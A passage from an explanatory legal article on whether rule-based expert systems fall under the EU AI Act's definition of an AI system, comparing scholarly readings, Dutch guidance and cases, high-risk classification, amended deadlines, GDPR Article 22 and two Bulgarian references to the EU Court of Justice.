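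- how much data or specialist knowledge went into development;
- how far the system creates know-how while it operates;
- how far its outputs are formally indeterminate, meaning that no formal standard fixes the right answer.

MYCIN does well on the first factor because of its 500 medical rules, and on the third because physicians can reasonably disagree about a diagnosis. The second is less clear, although MYCIN worked out new conclusions for each patient. The town's program does badly on all three because it has little knowledge, makes a trivial deduction and gives an answer that the benefit rules fully determine. The test's main attraction is that it separates MYCIN from the town's program even though both use an inference engine.

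But its result depends on how the first factor is worded. In a law firm's summary, *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*, Groß (2025) turns this factor into a choice between training on large amounts of data and using explicit rules. MYCIN's 500 rules would then count against classifying it as AI, although they count in favour under the Institute's wording. Groß concludes that a booking system with fixed business rules meets none of the factors to a relevant extent. This is right under either wording.

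In the consultation that opened in November 2024, the Institute objected to treating the mere ability to generate outputs as inference, since almost all software can do that. It wrote that this reading "would vastly expand the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026, *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*). Industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI, according to Poretschkin and Naeven, who cite the response from an association of consumer credit information suppliers. ICCL, a civil-society group, took the opposite view in its criticism of the guidelines. The dispute over regression is about how simple a learned model can be and still count as AI, so neither position settles whether hand-written rules count.

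### Where the readings disagree

The table applies each reading to the town's three programs, with three conditions.

| Reading | Fixed calculator | Inference engine | Learned, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship alone | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Hermanns and colleagues | Outside | Outside; their possible exception needs an extensive knowledge base | Inside |
| Recital 12's list of techniques | Outside | Inside | Inside |
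| Krönke's argument from purpose | Outside | Outside, because it is too simple | Inside as machine learning; his argument concerns rule-based systems |
| Poretschkin and Naeven | Outside (level 0) | Not on the scale | Inside (level 3), or arguably unclear (level 2) |
| Villalobos-Quesada | Outside | Unclear | Unclear: it inferred only during development |
| Three factors | Outside | Probably outside | Unclear: only the first factor points to AI |

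No reading of the Act discussed here counts the three-condition calculator as AI, so none supports the claim that every rule-based program is AI. Most readings do count the learned decision tree, and they differ mainly on whether the engine qualifies.

This particular engine may well be better classified as outside the Act's definition of AI. The list of techniques supports including it, but the recital also excludes simpler traditional software, and a program that one line of code could replace is hard to describe as anything else. This reasoning doesn't apply to MYCIN, which had to combine uncertain evidence and decide what to ask next. A sensible test would therefore depend on how much reasoning a program does, not just on whether it has an inference engine.

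With thirty conditions, some of the answers would change. Krönke's argument would cover the engine if its rules interacted in complicated ways, but it would also cover a calculator whose rules did the same. Hermanns and colleagues' exception might apply to the engine, depending on what "extensive" means. The authorship test would give the same answers as before. This is its main practical advantage, because a company can usually find out who wrote its rules but may argue for months about whether they are complex.

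### Practical guidance and a Dutch case

That advantage may explain why the authorship test is so common in practical guidance. The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) says in its *GenAI compliance FAQ* that systems running purely on rules set by people fall outside the definition. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), written for a confederation of data protection officers, lists knowledge-based approaches as a source of inference. Two sentences later, it contrasts AI with software that relies on predefined rules, even though an expert system fits both descriptions.

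*Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025), the Dutch central government's more detailed guide, treats inference as the main dividing line. It repeats the exclusion for human-defined rules, but places it under adaptiveness, which it says is not a hard requirement. Its explanation of the definition does not mention expert systems. It warns that the interpretation of the Act has yet to be proven in practice.

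In February 2026, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate applied the AI Act's definition of an AI system to four tools that the probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending. It found that OxRec is an AI system and that the other three, which assess male sex offenders, are not. Bijlsma and colleagues analyse these findings. OxRec's developers used data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners to work out how risk factors such as age and earlier convictions relate to reoffending, and the model doesn't change in use. The Inspectorate called this supervised machine learning and considered it enough to show a capability to infer.

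Bijlsma and colleagues find the reasoning convincing at first sight but have reservations. People chose the factors OxRec would use and how they would relate, and only the weights came from the data. That would put OxRec at level 1 of Poretschkin and Naeven's scale, which they leave undecided. But a common type of spam filter also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call it machine learning. Whether a method counts as statistics or machine learning seems to depend partly on who is using it.

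By the Inspectorate's reasoning, a Dutch town that learned its allowance rule from past decisions would have an AI system. If the town instead entered the same rule into an inference engine by hand, the program would be outside the Act according to the ministry's FAQ, but the Commission's description of knowledge-based systems suggests that the Act would cover it.

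## What changes if an expert system is an AI system, and who decides?

Very little changes for most products. The Commission says in paragraph 63 of its 2025 guidelines that most systems that meet the definition face no requirements under the AI Act. The Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025) even labels systems with minimal or no risk "not regulated".

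The bans in Article 5 apply to any AI system used in a prohibited way. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 4 also requires companies that provide or use AI systems to promote AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The July 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Companies used to have to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy as best they could, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that they now only have to take measures to support it.

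The heavy duties start with high-risk AI systems. Their providers need a risk management system, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The documentation should be easier to write for an expert system than for a neural network, because it has to explain the system's general logic and the reasons for the main design choices, and a knowledge base is already a readable list of rules. Testing could be harder. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, so MYCIN's developers would have had to decide how often its advice needed to be right.

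### Three expert systems

Suppose three companies sell expert systems, one for diagnosing houseplants, one for assessing eligibility for public benefits and one for diagnosing patients. All three systems have an inference engine and a large knowledge base written by specialists, and meet the definition of an AI system.

| Expert system | Route to high-risk status | Exception | High-risk rules apply from |
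|---|---|---|---|
| Houseplants | None | None needed | Never |
| Public benefits | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5(a) | Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk and do no profiling | 2 December 2027 |
| Patients | Article 6(1) and Annex I, as a medical device | Not high-risk by this route if the device needs no outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The houseplant program diagnoses root rot from a user's answers about yellow leaves and watering habits. Neither annex covers plant care. The company has to think about AI literacy and perhaps tell users they are dealing with AI, so it would gain almost nothing by proving its product is outside the definition.

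The benefits program is different because point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A heating allowance for poor households would probably count as such assistance.

The exception in Article 6(3) is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

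- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment;
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A program that only checks whether an application form is complete could qualify for the exception, but one that works out whether a household is in need could not, because its conclusion largely determines the decision. The exception also doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, as a benefits program may well do. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's health or economic situation.

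Adding a human check doesn't exempt the company from these rules. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III, and matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. The Commission would also assess linked AI systems together if they jointly influence a decision, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting its program into small modules.

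The patient program is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which normally requires such an assessment for diagnostic software. A simple device that the manufacturer may certify itself doesn't meet the second condition.

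The exception in Article 6(3) does not help the manufacturer, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, but that does not help either, because the diagnostic program is itself the product rather than a component. A program that sorts emergency patients by urgency is also listed in Annex III, so it could be high-risk even without an outside assessment.

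However, the Medical Device Regulation covers diagnostic software whether or not it is AI. A manufacturer that successfully argues its software is not AI avoids the AI Act's additional requirements but still has to satisfy medical device law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already protect people at least as well, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited. No product-safety law provides similar protection for a benefits program, so the definition matters most there, and the popular claim about rule-based software could do the most damage.

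### New dates and old systems

The amendment the EU published on 24 July 2026 did not change the definition of an AI system, but it postponed the high-risk rules. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

One reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

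The rules differ for machinery, which matters for expert systems that diagnose faults in industrial equipment. The European Parliament and Council took machinery out of the part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission will instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Many expert systems are older than the Act. Under Article 111(2), as amended, a high-risk AI system that was on the market before the high-risk rules took effect is subject to the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless.

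A company that first sold its diagnostic expert system to private clinics in 2015, for example, can keep selling the same design to new customers after 2 August 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. According to recital 39 of the amendment, the decisive date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market.

An old benefits program is exempt only temporarily. Under the same article, providers and users of high-risk AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. A town that bought its program in 2010 therefore still needs to know whether the program is an AI system.

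A significant change in the design of an expert system is hard to identify because the system's owners are supposed to keep editing the knowledge base. Recital 177 equates the phrase with "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An old expert system never had such an assessment, so the definition doesn't fit it neatly. Entering this year's benefit rates is presumably not significant. Extending a program from blood infections to cancer probably is, because that changes its purpose. Rewriting a third of the rules for the same purpose might or might not be significant.

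Companies cannot rely on the cut-off date in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. The Commission published the draft before the amendment became law, and its paragraph on Article 111(2) still gives 2 August 2026.

### Automated decisions that are not AI

In paragraph 9 of the same draft, the European Commission writes that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" falls within the Act, which confirms that software can make decisions about people without being AI. The Commission refers readers to its 2025 guidelines for the definition and adds no new test for rule-based software in the draft's general principles. Once a system meets the definition, the Commission considers only its intended purpose in determining whether Annex III covers it, so an expert system is not treated more leniently because people wrote its rules.

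The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, although Article 6(5) had required final guidelines by 2 February. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. There were no reports by early December that it had adopted one.

Software outside the AI Act can still fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent are exempt, but safeguards apply to them. Article 22 doesn't mention AI, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act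 leaves the GDPR's protection in place.

Article 22 would therefore apply to the town's one-line calculator if the town used it to refuse a heating allowance without an official looking at the case. The town could not rely on the argument that its software is too simple, though it might be able to rely on a law that authorises automated decisions.

If an official really makes the decision and uses the program's answer only as advice, Article 22 no longer applies. The program would still be high-risk under the AI Act if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and assesses eligibility.

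### Who decides

In practice, the provider first has to decide whether its product is an AI system. If it is, paragraph 13 of the European Commission's draft makes the provider responsible for assessing whether the system has a high-risk use, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. If in doubt, the provider can ask these authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk.

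A provider that uses the exception in Article 6(3) must document its assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database with a short summary of its reasons. A provider that concludes its product isn't AI has no such duty. If a company that sells a benefits program believes hand-written rules can never be AI, the program will be missing from the database, and an authority may not learn of it until someone complains.

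An authority that finds the program can reach a different conclusion from the company's. The Dutch inspectorate, for example, made its own assessment of the probation service's risk tools. Mistakes can be expensive because, under Article 99, larger companies that breach their duties for high-risk AI systems risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that thinks its expert system is outside the Act would be wise to record its reasons.

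If the company challenges the authority's decision, a national court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what the definition means. The Court's answer is authoritative, whereas both sets of Commission guidelines are only advice. Two cases from Bulgaria have already brought the Act before the Court. Smith believes they are the first in any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions directly (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026).

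### The two Bulgarian cases

In the first case, C-806/24, the mobile phone company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), from Inside Global Tech, the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86(1) of the AI Act. That article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems.

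In November 2024, the Sofia District Court sent the EU Court of Justice 17 questions, published in the Official Journal as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). The Sofia court asks whether the customer may know which algorithm and parameters produced the invoices, whether a court can demand the source code, and whether a judge can review the automated decision. It also asks whether lawyers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company uses such a system. Many of the other questions are about consumer law, including how much a phone company may charge for ending a contract early.

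None of the 17 questions is about what counts as an AI system. The Sofia court uses "artificial intelligence" and "automated decisions" almost interchangeably, so the Court of Justice might point out that the Act covers only some automated decisions. But it could reject the claim without interpreting the definition, because the right to an explanation applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which don't include phone billing. The program would also be a poor test of the definition, because if it only multiplies usage by price, it is much closer to the town's calculator than to MYCIN.

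The case still appears to be pending. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026) does not include it among selected consumer judgments from July to October. The review does report that on 8 October 2026 the Court ruled in two Romanian cases that national courts can declare disproportionate early-termination fees in telecom contracts unfair. This ruling overlaps with several of the Sofia court's questions and might help that court decide the customer's case without relying on the AI Act.

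The second case, C-245/25, comes closer to the definition. It is a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, before the same Sofia court. An expert used accident-simulation software to prepare a report that the court would base its judgment on. According to EU Law Radar, a website that follows EU cases, the program generates automated outcomes or uses elements of AI. Its makers did not intend it for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards. He also checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge.

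The court referred ten questions, ranging from how to classify the software under the Act to whether anyone can invoke the Act in proceedings that began before it applied. One is whether software used in expert reports is a high-risk AI system, according to PAI, a tracker of AI laws that lists the case as pending. Only an AI system can be a high-risk AI system, so a full answer would have to address the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). That could matter for expert systems if the simulation turns out to run on human-written formulas and rules.

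The Court could still avoid ruling on the definition by holding that the Act did not yet apply or that the software has no high-risk purpose. The closest entry in Annex III is point 8(a), which covers AI systems intended to help judicial authorities interpret facts and law, and the makers of a simulation program probably did not intend it for that use. Smith wrote in May 2026 that both references concern Article 86 and that neither could yet succeed on that basis. If he is right, providers and national authorities will have to apply the definition to expert systems without the Court's help until another case reaches it.
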